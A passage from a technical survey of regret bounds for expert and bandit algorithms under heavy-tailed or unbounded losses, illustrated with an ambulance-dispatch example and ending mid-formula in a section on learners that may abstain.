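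LoOT-Free FTRL has expected regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\log K}$ and does not need $\theta$ as an input, but the constants in the proof are large. The table compares it with AdaHedge for 10,000 rounds of the two-point losses, with random signs and a second moment of 1.

| | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | 152 | 263 |
| Expected largest loss | 200 | 2,000 |
| AdaHedge's bound | 1,320 | 22,900 |
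| LoOT-Free FTRL's bound | 2,280 | 3,420 |

For a service with ten procedures, the older algorithm still has the better guarantee. The new one is better when there are many options.

LoOT-Free OMD has a slightly weaker bound, of order $\sqrt{\theta T\log(KT)}$, but does better on easy problems. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the best option's mean loss is at least $\Delta$ below every other option's, the algorithm's regret is of order $\theta\log(KT)/\Delta$. The constant in the proof is 3,600, so with $\theta=\Delta=1$ this bound is vacuous for the example.

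Moulin and colleagues ran experiments with between 15 and 135 options and 20 rounds per option. One option had a mean loss of 0 and the others a mean of 1. Each loss also had a $1/T$ chance of a spike of size $\sqrt{KT}$, up or down. AdaHedge, Squint and a version of Hedge had considerably higher regret than the new algorithms, even though the researchers told Squint and the version of Hedge the largest loss in advance. When the spikes had size 2, only Squint did noticeably worse. The large spikes have a second moment of $K$, not 1, and each option has about one per run, so the experiment is harsher than the theoretical example. Because the second moment grows with the number of options, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

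Skipping an extreme loss can be disastrous when that loss is evidence of danger. Suppose LoOT-Free OMD has given the tenth procedure a share of 99 per cent when that procedure causes a catastrophe with a loss of a million. Each of the other nine procedures has done better than the learner by 990,000, and the algorithm skips this difference as too large. The tenth procedure's difference is only 10,000, because the learner's loss was close to that procedure's. Its share therefore stays at about 99 per cent.

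The same thing happens at the next ten catastrophes. In the example, the algorithm accepts a repeated difference only when it has occurred at least $\ln(KT)=11.5$ times, and even the twelfth catastrophe just lowers the share to about 97 per cent. AdaHedge, in a similar position, cut the share to about 1 per cent after the first catastrophe.

### Losses with infinite variance

A loss that LoOT-Free OMD skips still enters the sum of squares, so it slows all later learning. This does more damage when the second moment is infinite. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume only that the moment of order $1+\epsilon$ is at most $\theta$, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. They prove that the best achievable regret is of order

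$$(\theta T)^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}(\log K)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}} .$$

With $\epsilon=1$, this bound is the familiar $\sqrt{\theta T\log K}$. In the running example with $\theta=1$, it is about 152 for $\epsilon=1$, 613 for $\epsilon=0.5$ and 4,670 for $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the regret becomes nearly linear in $T$. A loss of size $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ that occurs on average once in $T$ rounds has a $(1+\epsilon)$-th moment of exactly 1, so the best possible bound grows with $T$ at the same rate as the largest loss to expect from a single option.

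The LoOT-Free algorithms are worse than this rate by a factor that grows as a power of $K$. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the factor is about $K^{1/6}$, or 1.5 for ten options and 3.2 for a thousand. Shibukawa and Ito avoid this factor by measuring scale differently. If the current scale is $s$, a difference of $x$ counts as the smaller of $x^2/s$ and $|x|$, so its effect is quadratic when $|x|$ is below $s$ and linear above that. Their algorithm attains the best rate without knowing either $\epsilon$ or $\theta$.

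### Forecasts with squared errors

Heavy tails do much less harm when they affect all options almost equally. Suppose ten forecasters predict how far the day's number of emergency calls will be from its average, and the loss is the squared error. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 0 has a loss of 10,000 and a forecast of 1 has a loss of 9,801, a difference of only 199. The square of the outcome cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the difference grows linearly with the outcome.

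Moulin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $(Y^2+\sigma)\log(KT)$, where $Y$ bounds the size of the forecasts and $\sigma$ bounds the second moment of the outcomes. An older bound depends on the largest squared error. If the outcome is $\sqrt T$ with probability $1/T$ and otherwise zero, that error is of order $T$, so the older bound grows linearly in $T$.

### Noisy gradients

In online convex optimization, the learner chooses from a continuous range of decisions, such as how to divide a budget between districts, instead of from a list of options. The loss is a convex function of the decision, and the learner sees only an estimate of the function's gradient, its slope at the chosen point. Gradient descent takes a step in the direction that lowers the estimated loss. If the step leads outside the permitted range, the algorithm moves to the nearest permitted point.

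Here, the heavy tail is usually in the estimation error rather than the loss. If the true slope is at most $G$ and permitted decisions are at most $D$ apart, no decision can be worse than another by more than $GD$ in one round. The theory therefore covers extreme measurement errors, but it covers catastrophic true losses only if $G$ is correspondingly large.

Researchers knew that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version for a single fixed objective, can diverge if the noise has infinite variance. Many therefore clipped the gradients, shrinking any that exceeded a threshold. Liu (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, proved that this is unnecessary for expected regret if the range of decisions is bounded. If the noise has a $p$-th moment of at most $\sigma^p$, with $p$ between 1 and 2, plain gradient descent has expected regret of order

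$$GD\sqrt T+\sigma D\,T^{1/p},$$

which is the best possible. With $G$, $D$ and $\sigma$ all equal to 1 and $p=1.5$, the two terms are 100 and 464 over 10,000 rounds.

The usual proof fails because it takes the expected value of the squared gradient, which is infinite for $p<2$. Liu notes that a step cannot move the decision by more than $D$, however large the gradient. This lets him replace the squared noise with its $p$-th power times a power of $D$, which has a finite expected value. AdaGrad, a standard method that divides its steps by the square root of the sum of squared gradients so far, attains the same bound without knowing $G$, $\sigma$ or $p$.

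When the range of decisions is unlimited, one extreme gradient can send the next decision arbitrarily far away. Zhang and Cutkosky (2022), in *Parameter-free Regret in High Probability with Heavy Tails*, therefore clip the gradients. Clipping biases the estimates, and the bias adds more to the regret when decisions are larger, so they also add a penalty that discourages large decisions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret against a decision of size $|u|$ is then of order $|u|\,T^{1/p}\log(1/\delta)$, up to further logarithmic factors.

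Zhang and Cutkosky want a guarantee for a single run because online decisions can't be undone. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is much weaker by this standard, even when the variance is finite. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) proves that, on an unlimited range, the number of steps SGD needs can grow like $1/\sqrt\beta$, where $\beta$ is the permitted chance of failure. At that rate, reducing the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many steps. For clipped methods, the number grows with $\log(1/\beta)$, so the same reduction only doubles it. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) proves a lower bound that depends polynomially on $1/\beta$ for every method that weights its gradients by amounts fixed in advance.

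Liu doubts that a bounded range solves this problem for the classical methods. He gives an example on the interval from −1 to 1 where the last decision of gradient descent with the standard step sizes has no useful high-probability guarantee. The average of all decisions might still have one.

*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) extends the bound on expected regret to a comparator that moves over time. If the comparator moves a total distance of $P$, the noise term becomes $\sigma D\,T^{1/p}\Lambda^{(p-1)/p}$, where $\Lambda=1+P/D$. The algorithm needs no information about the noise or the distance. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, the noise term grows by a factor of order $\delta^{-1/p}$. For $p=1.5$ and a failure chance of 1 in 1,000, $\delta^{-1/p}$ is 100.

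Aggarwal proves that nobody can improve this factor under his assumption, which limits the noise on average over all possible runs. With probability $\delta$, the noise could be $\delta^{-1/p}$ times $\sigma$ in every round of a run without exceeding this limit. Zhang and Cutkosky obtain a logarithm because they limit the noise in each round whatever happened in earlier rounds, which rules out such runs.

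### The single worst round

A moment condition limits the chance of a catastrophe for every learner, even one that picks at random. If the second moment of a loss is at most $\theta$, the probability that the loss reaches $x$ is at most $\theta/x^2$. With $\theta=1$, a loss of 1,000 or more has a probability of at most one in a million per round, and at most 1 per cent over 10,000 rounds.

The regret bound usefully limits the number of catastrophes only if they are fairly common. Suppose each option causes a catastrophe of size $M$ with probability at most $q$ per round, so that $\theta$ is about $qM^2$. If we ignore routine losses and the constant in the bound, dividing $\sqrt{\theta T\ln K}$ by $M$ limits the expected number of extra catastrophes to $\sqrt{qT\ln K}$. But no learner can expect more than $qT$ catastrophes in total, so the regret bound gives a lower limit only if $qT$ exceeds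 $\ln K$, which is 2.3 for ten options. With LoOT-Free FTRL's constant, $qT$ would have to exceed about 520. If $q$ is one in a million, $qT$ is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds, and the regret bound adds nothing.

The service also needs a value for $\theta$, even if its algorithm doesn't. With the two-point losses, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the ten options has a spike in 10,000 rounds, in which case the second moment of the data is zero. The true second moment is 1 if a spike is 316, and a million if it is 316,000. The service can distinguish these cases only if it knows something about how its procedures fail.

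## Heavy-tailed losses when only the chosen option's loss is seen

With bandit feedback, a learner sees an option's loss only in the rounds when it chooses that option. If losses are heavy-tailed, the average over hundreds of such rounds can be far from the option's mean loss, because one rare, enormous loss can dominate the average or be missing from it. The usual remedy is to replace the average with an estimate that extreme losses can't move far. This gives good regret bounds, but the estimate changes slowly, or not at all, after a catastrophe.

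*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) is the foundational paper on this setting. As in the standard analysis of UCB, it assumes that each option's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It replaces the loss ceiling with an upper bound of $\theta$ on each option's moment of order $1+\epsilon$, the same condition that Shibukawa and Ito later applied to full information.

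### Why the plain average fails

UCB subtracts a confidence width from each option's average loss. This width has to cover the likely error of that average, and heavy tails make the error much larger.

Suppose an option's loss is 200 with probability 1 in 40,000 and otherwise zero. Its mean is 0.005 and its second moment is 1. In 100 uses, there is a 0.25 per cent chance of at least one loss of 200, which raises the average loss to 2 or more. If the losses were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, the chance of the average exceeding the mean by 1 or more would be below 1 in $10^{22}$.

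For bounded losses, the width needed for an error probability of $\delta$ grows only with the square root of $\ln(1/\delta)$. For losses with variance $v$, Bubeck and colleagues prove that a plain average of $n$ losses needs a width of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{3v}{\delta n}},$$

and that no valid width is smaller by more than a constant factor. This matters because UCB has to reduce $\delta$ as the run goes on, to about $1/t^2$ in round $t$. In round 10,000, an option with 1,000 uses and a variance of 1 would need a width of 548.

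Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out that a learner with such widths ends up choosing at random, because the widths outgrow any difference between the options. If the learner instead keeps the narrow width for bounded losses, one very large loss can make it abandon the best option.

### The truncated mean

The simplest repair is to leave out extreme losses. The truncated mean keeps the loss from an option's $s$-th use only if its size is at most

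$$\Bigl(\frac{\theta s}{\ln(1/\delta)}\Bigr)^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}.$$

It enters any larger loss as zero, then averages as usual. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate exceeds the true mean by at most

$$4\,\theta^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}\Bigl(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}},$$

and the same limit applies to errors in the other direction. In the example above, this reduces the width from 548 to 0.54.

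Leaving out losses above a cut-off $B$ changes the mean by at most $\theta/B^\epsilon$, so raising $B$ reduces this bias. But raising $B$ also allows more random error in the average, because the remaining losses can be as large as $B$. Raising the cut-off each time the option is chosen makes both errors shrink as more of its losses are observed.

Bubeck and colleagues call UCB with an estimate of this kind Robust UCB. If an option's mean loss is $\Delta$ above the best option's, it adds at most

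$$8\Bigl(\frac{4\theta}{\Delta}\Bigr)^{\frac1\epsilon}\ln T+5\Delta$$

to the regret. With $\epsilon=1$, this is of order $\ln T/\Delta$, the same as for bounded losses. A finite variance is therefore enough for the usual rate, if the learner knows a limit on the second moment.

### What truncation does to a catastrophe

With $\theta=1$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the cut-off at the hundredth use is about 4.7. If the ambulance service has a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 on that use, the truncated mean counts that loss as zero. The cut-off reaches 1,000 only after 4.6 million uses. The learner never restores the discarded loss, because Robust UCB lowers $\delta$ over time, which lowers the cut-off for every past use.

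This is sound for estimating a mean if the second-moment assumption is true. Losses of 1,000 or more then contribute at most 0.001 to the mean, but counting one of them in an average of 100 losses would add at least 10, which is at least 10,000 times their true contribution.

If the assumption is false, the algorithm can choose the worst option most of the time. Suppose the tenth procedure loses 0.1 on an ordinary day but causes a catastrophe of size 1,000 on one day in 100, while the other nine always lose 0.5. The tenth procedure's true mean loss is about 10 and its second moment about 10,000, but the service has set $\theta=1$. The algorithm therefore counts every catastrophe as a zero, which is less than the loss on an ordinary day, so each catastrophe makes the procedure look slightly better. Over a million rounds, Robust UCB uses the tenth procedure about 98 per cent of the time and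 causes roughly 9,800 catastrophes.

A correct $\theta$ helps a great deal, but the estimate still leaves out the early catastrophes. If an option causes a catastrophe of size $M$ with probability $q$ per use and negligible losses otherwise, $\theta$ is $qM^2$. The cut-off then reaches $M$ after $\ln(1/\delta)/q$ uses. By then the option has caused $\ln(1/\delta)$ catastrophes on average, which is about 28 towards the end of a million rounds, whatever $M$ and $q$ are.

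Dividing the regret bound by $\Delta=qM$ gives a limit of about $32\ln T/q$ uses of the dangerous option, and so about $32\ln T$ expected catastrophes, or 442 over a million rounds. For UCB1, which uses only the range, Seldin's limit of roughly $6\ln T/q^2$ uses gives about 8,300 catastrophes when $q$ is 1 per cent. Knowing the second moment is therefore far more useful than knowing the range, but the service has to know the second moment before it has seen how often the procedure fails.

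### Median of means

The truncated mean cuts off losses by their distance from zero, so adding 1,000 to every loss would change the learner's choices. The median of means divides an option's losses into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. It avoids this sensitivity to shifts because its error depends on how widely the losses spread around their own mean.

For $\delta=0.01$, Bubeck and colleagues use 37 blocks. The weak guarantee for plain averages is enough to prove that each block's average is close to the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the block averages can be far off only if about half of them are wrong in the same direction, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks.

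One catastrophe affects only one block. After 1,000 uses, each block contains 27 losses, and 18 or fewer catastrophes can't push the median above the range of the unaffected blocks. An option that fails once in 100 uses would have a catastrophe in about nine blocks, so its estimate would look like that of an option that never fails. After 10,000 uses, the option has had about 100 catastrophes. The blocks are then ten times as long and about 93 per cent of them contain a catastrophe, so the median reflects the danger.

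Computing the median of means doesn't require $\theta$ or $\epsilon$, but Robust UCB still needs both to set the confidence width.

### The best possible rate

When the gaps between options can be arbitrarily small, the best worst-case regret grows like

$$\theta^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}K^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}T^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}},$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Over a million rounds, $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ is 1,000 for $\epsilon=1$, 10,000 for $\epsilon=0.5$ and about 285,000 for $\epsilon=0.1$. The proven constants are far apart. With ten options and $\epsilon=\theta=1$, the upper bound for Robust UCB with truncation is about 94,000 and the lower bound for every algorithm is about 32.

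The lower bound comes from options that usually give no reward but occasionally give a large one. For $\epsilon=1$ and a gap of 0.1, the better option gives a reward of 5 once in 25 uses, and the worse one gives the same reward once in 50. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the reward is almost 10 million, and the better option gives it once in 49 million uses. Both pairs have means of 0.2 and 0.1 and satisfy the moment condition with $\theta=1$. In the second pair, a learner with a million rounds will probably never see the reward, so it will have no evidence about which option is better.

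When the learner sees every option's loss, the best rate that Shibukawa and Ito prove has $\log K$ in place of $K$. With ten options, seeing only the chosen option's loss therefore raises the rate by a factor of about 2.1 for $\epsilon=1$, but only 1.1 for $\epsilon=0.1$. With very heavy tails, the problem is hard mostly because the decisive losses are rare, and seeing every option's loss hardly makes it easier.

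### When the tail parameters are unknown

Both $\theta$ and $\epsilon$ describe events that the learner has rarely or never seen. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can match the best rate without knowing them, unless it has some other information. If the second moment could be either $\theta$ or a much larger $\theta'$, then in at least one of the two cases regret exceeds the best rate by a factor of order $(\theta'/\theta)^{1/4}$. This factor is about 32 when the ratio is a million, and it has no upper limit because the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Not knowing $\epsilon$ raises regret above the best rate by a factor of at least order $T^{1/16}$.

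The difficulty is the hidden jackpot, as in Hadiji and Stoltz's proof for an unknown range. An assumption called truncated non-negativity rules it out. It requires that, for any threshold, the best option's losses beyond that threshold contribute at least zero in total to its mean, so its extreme outcomes cannot be good on balance. Losses that are never negative, such as the ambulance service's, always satisfy this.

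Under this assumption, the algorithm AdaR-UCB achieves nearly the same bounds as Robust UCB without knowing $\theta$ or $\epsilon$. It uses half of each option's losses to find a cut-off $B$ that solves

$$\sum_s\min\Bigl\{\frac{\ell_s^2}{B^2},\,1\Bigr\}=5.83\,\ln(1/\delta),$$

and computes a truncated mean from the other half. A loss above the cut-off adds exactly 1 to the sum, however large it is. Near round 10,000, the right-hand side is about 149. If routine losses are small, the cut-off can't reach the size of a catastrophe until 149 catastrophes have occurred in the half that sets it, or about 300 in all. The assumption holds throughout, and the regret bound is nearly optimal.

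Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, determine how much regret increases without such an assumption. For $\epsilon=1$, suppose worst-case regret grows like $T^d$ and regret in each particular problem like $T^c$. They prove that $c+2d\ge2$. A worst-case bound also holds in each particular problem, so we can take $c\le d$. Then $3d\ge2$, and the smallest possible $d$ is 2/3. The table shows the resulting rates over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options.

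| $\epsilon$ | Both parameters known | $\theta$ unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 285,000 | 316,000 | 433,000 |

The last column is for an algorithm tuned to do as well as possible at $\epsilon=1$. Its regret is sublinear for every fixed $\epsilon$, but no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for all $\epsilon$ at once, because the exponent approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

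The algorithm that achieves these rates tries every option on a schedule, compares their medians of means, and then commits to the best one, so a later catastrophe can't change its choice.

### Hidden gains and hidden losses

Truncated non-negativity is stronger than necessary. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, look for the weakest condition on the best option that lets a learner adapt. In terms of rewards, take any set of outcomes with a small total probability $p$. Let $b$ be the amount by which those outcomes raise the mean, and $v$ the variance of the remaining outcomes, multiplied by $1-p$. The condition is

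$$b\le a\sqrt{pv}$$

for some constant $a$ and every such set with $p$ up to a limit $q$. After about $1/p$ uses, the rare outcomes have typically not occurred yet, and the average of the others has a standard error of about $\sqrt{pv}$. The condition therefore requires that the hidden part of the mean be no larger than a few standard errors, so that a wider confidence interval can cover it.

Suppose an option gives a reward of 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, and a larger reward once in 1,000 uses. With $a=1$, the condition allows the larger reward to be about 16 but not 2,000.

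Do and Nguyen prove that their algorithm, VT-UCB, has logarithmic regret under this condition if it is given $a$ and $q$, even when the options have finite means but no higher moments. The coefficient of $\ln T$ can grow exponentially as the gap between options shrinks. They also prove, conversely, that if a learner limits its tries of inferior options to a number proportional to $\ln T$, its regret grows like a power of $T$ on any distribution that violates the corresponding condition.

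The condition restricts only hidden gains, and only on the best option. This is enough for a regret bound, because a learner keeps using an option with a hidden catastrophe until it discovers the catastrophe. But VT-UCB leaves out the $24\ln T$ most extreme observations of each option, which is 332 over a million rounds, so an option could cause 332 catastrophes before any of them entered the estimate of its mean.

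### Adversaries, features and changing states

The results above assume that each option's loss distribution never changes. *Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits* (Huang, Dai and Huang, 2022) was the first paper to let an adversary choose new heavy-tailed distributions in every round. The rate $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ is still achievable, and under truncated non-negativity one of the paper's algorithms achieves it without knowing the tail parameters.

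A "best-of-both-worlds" algorithm has near-optimal regret against an adversary and logarithmic regret when the distributions are fixed, without knowing which case it faces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *uniINF*, achieve this with unknown tail parameters, again under truncated non-negativity. Their algorithm, uniINF, compares each loss with a threshold

$$\frac{S}{4(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the chosen option's share and $S$ is a running measure of scale that starts at 4. If a loss exceeds the threshold, the algorithm enters it as zero when it updates the shares, but caps it at the threshold when it updates $S$. Without this second step, the algorithm could skip large losses repeatedly and never react.

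But the reaction is very small. In the running example, if $S$ is still about 4 and the tenth procedure has a share of 99 per cent, the threshold is 100. A catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 then counts as zero and raises $S$ by about 0.03 per cent, so the procedure keeps its share and the algorithm will count the next catastrophe as zero too.

In *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, Zhao, Ito and Li (2025) remove the assumption of truncated non-negativity, which is hard to check when losses can be negative. Their algorithm subtracts a bonus from each option's estimated loss to make up for gains that truncation may have removed. It needs the tail parameters to calculate that bonus.

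The theory also extends to linear bandits, where an option's expected loss is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of ambulances at each station. Observing one option's loss therefore helps the learner estimate the losses of others. With $d$ features and finite variance, $\sqrt{d\log K}$ replaces $\sqrt K$ in the regret bound. For 10,000 procedures described by ten features, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 10.

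In a Markov decision process, the learner's choices also change the state it faces next, as they do in ambulance dispatch. Zhuang and Sui prove that when rewards have infinite variance, learning their means eventually adds more regret than learning how actions change the state. They also adapt DQN, the Atari-playing program, to set rewards larger in size than a threshold to zero. The threshold rises as the program revisits similar situations. A catastrophe counts as −1 under DQN's fixed clipping, but under the new rule it counts as 0 until the threshold is high enough.

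*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) achieves regret of order $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ over $T$ episodes against an adversary and logarithmic regret in stable conditions. If the learner doesn't know how actions change the state, the results again require truncated non-negativity, and the regret in stable conditions becomes squared-logarithmic.

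Every episode in their model begins in the same state. Zhuang and Sui likewise assume either episodes of fixed length or a process in which the learner can reach any state from any other. The losses in these models can be arbitrarily large, but no loss leaves the learner in a state it can't recover from.

### Losses without a mean

If even the mean doesn't exist, expected regret is undefined. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier*, call such tails "super heavy" and define regret without the mean. They model each reward as a fixed centre plus symmetric noise, so the centre is the median. The noise exceeds $y$ in size with probability at most $y^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ can be any positive number. Regret is the difference between the best option's centre and the chosen option's, summed over all rounds.

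The estimator takes the median of each block and then averages the medians, which reverses the order used in the median of means. With probability at least $1-2e^{-m/8}$, the median of $m$ noise terms is at most $4^{1/\alpha}$ in absolute value, so the medians behave almost like bounded losses. The learner uses an option many times in a row, passes the estimate to an ordinary bandit algorithm as a single reward, and obtains regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

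This is better than the $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ lower bound for heavy-tailed losses that do have a mean. The two results are consistent because the lower bound uses options whose rare outcomes all lie on one side, which symmetry rules out. But the constants are large. Over a million rounds with $\alpha=1$ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires about 94,000 uses for a single estimate, so the learner can make only about ten choices.

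Symmetry describes an ambulance service's losses poorly, because no day is as good as a catastrophe is bad. Without symmetry, the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are if they happen less than half the time. Suppose again that the tenth procedure loses 0.1 on ordinary days and causes a catastrophe on one day in 100, while the others always lose 0.5. Its median loss is 0.1, so it is the best option by this standard even if the loss from a catastrophe is infinite. *Fast UCB-type algorithms for stochastic bandits with heavy and super heavy symmetric noise* (2024) tests asymmetric noise in simulations, but its proofs also assume symmetry.

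Even when the noise is symmetric, low regret against the median is a poor guide to the learner's total loss. With $\alpha=0.5$, the noise over 10,000 rounds typically adds up to a sum on the order of 100 million, positive or negative. A learner that chooses the option with the lowest median loss in every round has zero regret but is still exposed to that sum. By this measure, an option with the same median and no noise would be equally good.

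## Capped gains and uncapped losses

A good dispatch procedure can at best cut a patient's wait to zero, but a bad one can kill the patient. Liaw and Plaut build this asymmetry into their model of a learner that can abstain, because one action can do unlimited harm but rarely brings unlimited benefit. Since gains are capped, a learner that refuses an option gives up at most the cap in each round, and it doesn't have to return to options that look bad in case they offer a huge gain. Uncapped losses are harder to handle, because bandit algorithms learn about an option by trying it.

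### The cost of trying every option once

UCB's optimistic estimates follow a principle called optimism under uncertainty, which makes an option that the learner has never tried look attractive. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. An option whose mean reward is $\Delta$ below the best one's adds at most

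$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta}+\Bigl(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Bigr)\Delta$$

to the expected regret. The first term is the cost of telling the option apart from the best one. The second covers a few tries that the algorithm may make however bad the option is. It is at most 4.3, because $\Delta$ can't exceed 1.

*Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) studies rewards with normally distributed noise, for which an option worse than the best by $\Delta$ adds regret of order $\Delta+\ln T/\Delta$. Without a limit on $\Delta$, the first term can dominate. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, an option that is 0.1 worse than the best adds about 92, nearly all of it from the tries needed to tell the two apart. An option that is 1,000 worse adds about 1,000, because even the single try needed to identify it adds that much. Lattimore therefore considers only gaps of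 at most 1 when he defines worst-case regret, since otherwise trying each option once could add any amount of regret.

With heavy-tailed losses that have a finite mean, the algorithm can still experiment, because the expected loss from each try is finite. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the design of "ethical" medical trials as the original application of bandits, but its basic model assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

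### Heaven or Hell

If a mistake can be permanent, a learner needs some information beyond what it can find out by trying. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) shows this with an example in which the learner chooses between two actions in the first round. One leads to "heaven", where it receives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other to "hell", where it never receives any reward. It can't leave either. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, every algorithm has an expected regret of about $T/2$, even if it knows everything except which action is which.

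*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a pair of environments in which actions have permanent effects, identical except that the actions are swapped, to prove that no algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment. Sublinear regret requires that the learner can recover from its mistakes. All rewards in these examples lie between 0 and 1, so bounding the rewards doesn't make errors repairable when actions have permanent effects. Liaw and Plaut describe a version without permanent effects, in which one action has an unlimited positive reward and the other an unlimited negative one, and the learner can again only guess which is which.

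*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that if the comparator starts from whatever state the learner has reached, a learner that has entered hell counts as successful. To avoid this problem, authors assume that every error can be repaired, give the learner prior knowledge, or let it consult a mentor. Liaw and Plaut give the learner prior knowledge of one situation in which acting is beneficial and one action that is always safe.

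### Acting or abstaining

Suppose the ambulance service has bought a dispatch program. For each call, it can let either the program or a human dispatcher choose the ambulance. The program works well under ordinary conditions, but nobody knows how it behaves in a flood.

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees an input $x$ in each round, a list of $n$ numbers describing the situation. For the ambulance service these could be the traffic and the number of calls waiting, each measured as a deviation from its usual value. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin then measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The learner either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits, for an average reward of $r(x)$. Here committing means using the program, and abstaining means leaving the call to the dispatcher. The model makes three assumptions about $r$:

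$$r(x)\le 1,\qquad r(0)>0,\qquad |r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The last condition, Lipschitz continuity, limits how much the reward can differ between similar inputs. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution. After committing, the learner sees the reward plus random noise. Abstaining reveals nothing about what the program would have done.

Regret compares the learner with a policy that makes the better choice for every input:

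$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\max\{r(x_t),0\}-y_t\,r(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the learner commits and 0 if it abstains. Never committing has regret of at most $T$, because it misses a reward of at most 1 in each round.

Since the reward is positive at the origin and falls at a rate of at most $L$, committing at distance $d$ can't lose more than $Ld$ on average. The loss therefore has a ceiling for each input, but no single ceiling covers all inputs. With $L=1$, the ceiling is 3 at distance 3 and 10,000 at distance 10,000.

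### A careless first round

Liaw and Plaut's first theorem shows what happens to a learner that commits in the first round without looking at the input. Suppose the distance exceeds $d$ with probability $1/d$, for every $d\ge1$. Half of all inputs are then within a distance of 2, but the average distance is infinite. Let the reward for committing be

$$r(x)=1-L\|x\| ,$$

which satisfies all three assumptions. The better choice in the first round has a reward of at least 0, so committing causes regret of at least $L\|x_1\|-1$. The expected value of this is infinite. Regret in later rounds is never negative and can't cancel it, so the total expected regret is infinite too.

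The same argument covers a learner that commits with a fixed probability, such as 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of infinity is still infinite. It also covers one that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits whatever the input is. UCB1 behaves like this when it tries every option once. But a learner that commits only when the input is close to the origin has a finite expected loss from its first try.

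### When every input is unfamiliar

Looking at the input doesn't help if no input is familiar. In Liaw and Plaut's second theorem, every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The reward for committing is one of two functions,

$$r^+(x)=1\qquad\text{or}\qquad r^-(x)=1-L\|x\| .$$

Under $r^+$, the program works everywhere, so the learner should always commit. Under $r^-$, every commit has a reward of $1-LT$, so the learner should always abstain if $T > 1/L$.

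Until it first commits, the learner sees only zeros in both cases, so it behaves in the same way. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever commits if it sees nothing but zeros before then. Under $r^-$, a single commit costs $LT-1$, so its expected regret is at least $q(LT-1)$. Under $r^+$, a learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 in all $T$ rounds, so its expected regret is at least $(1-q)T$. The sum of the two is a weighted average of $LT-1$ and $T$, and a weighted average is at least as large as the smaller number:

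$$q(LT-1)+(1-q)T\;\ge\;\min\{LT-1,\;T\}.$$

The larger of the two expected regrets is therefore at least half this minimum, which grows in proportion to $T$. With $L=1$ and 1,000 rounds, every learner has an expected regret of at least 499.5 in one of the two cases.

The proof works only if the inputs move further away as the horizon grows. If they stayed at a distance of 1,000, a learner with a million rounds could commit once, lose at most 999 on average, and learn something about the program from the result. In this model, a loss is therefore irreparable only for a fixed horizon.

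### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains if the input is further than about $\ln T$ from the origin, which is 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the region within this radius into cubic bins with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Rewards within a bin differ by at most $L\sqrt n\,w$, so the algorithm can keep a single average for each bin.

When an input falls in a bin where the learner has committed $k$ times, with an average reward of $\hat\mu$, the algorithm checks whether

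$$\hat\mu+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt n\,w<0 .$$

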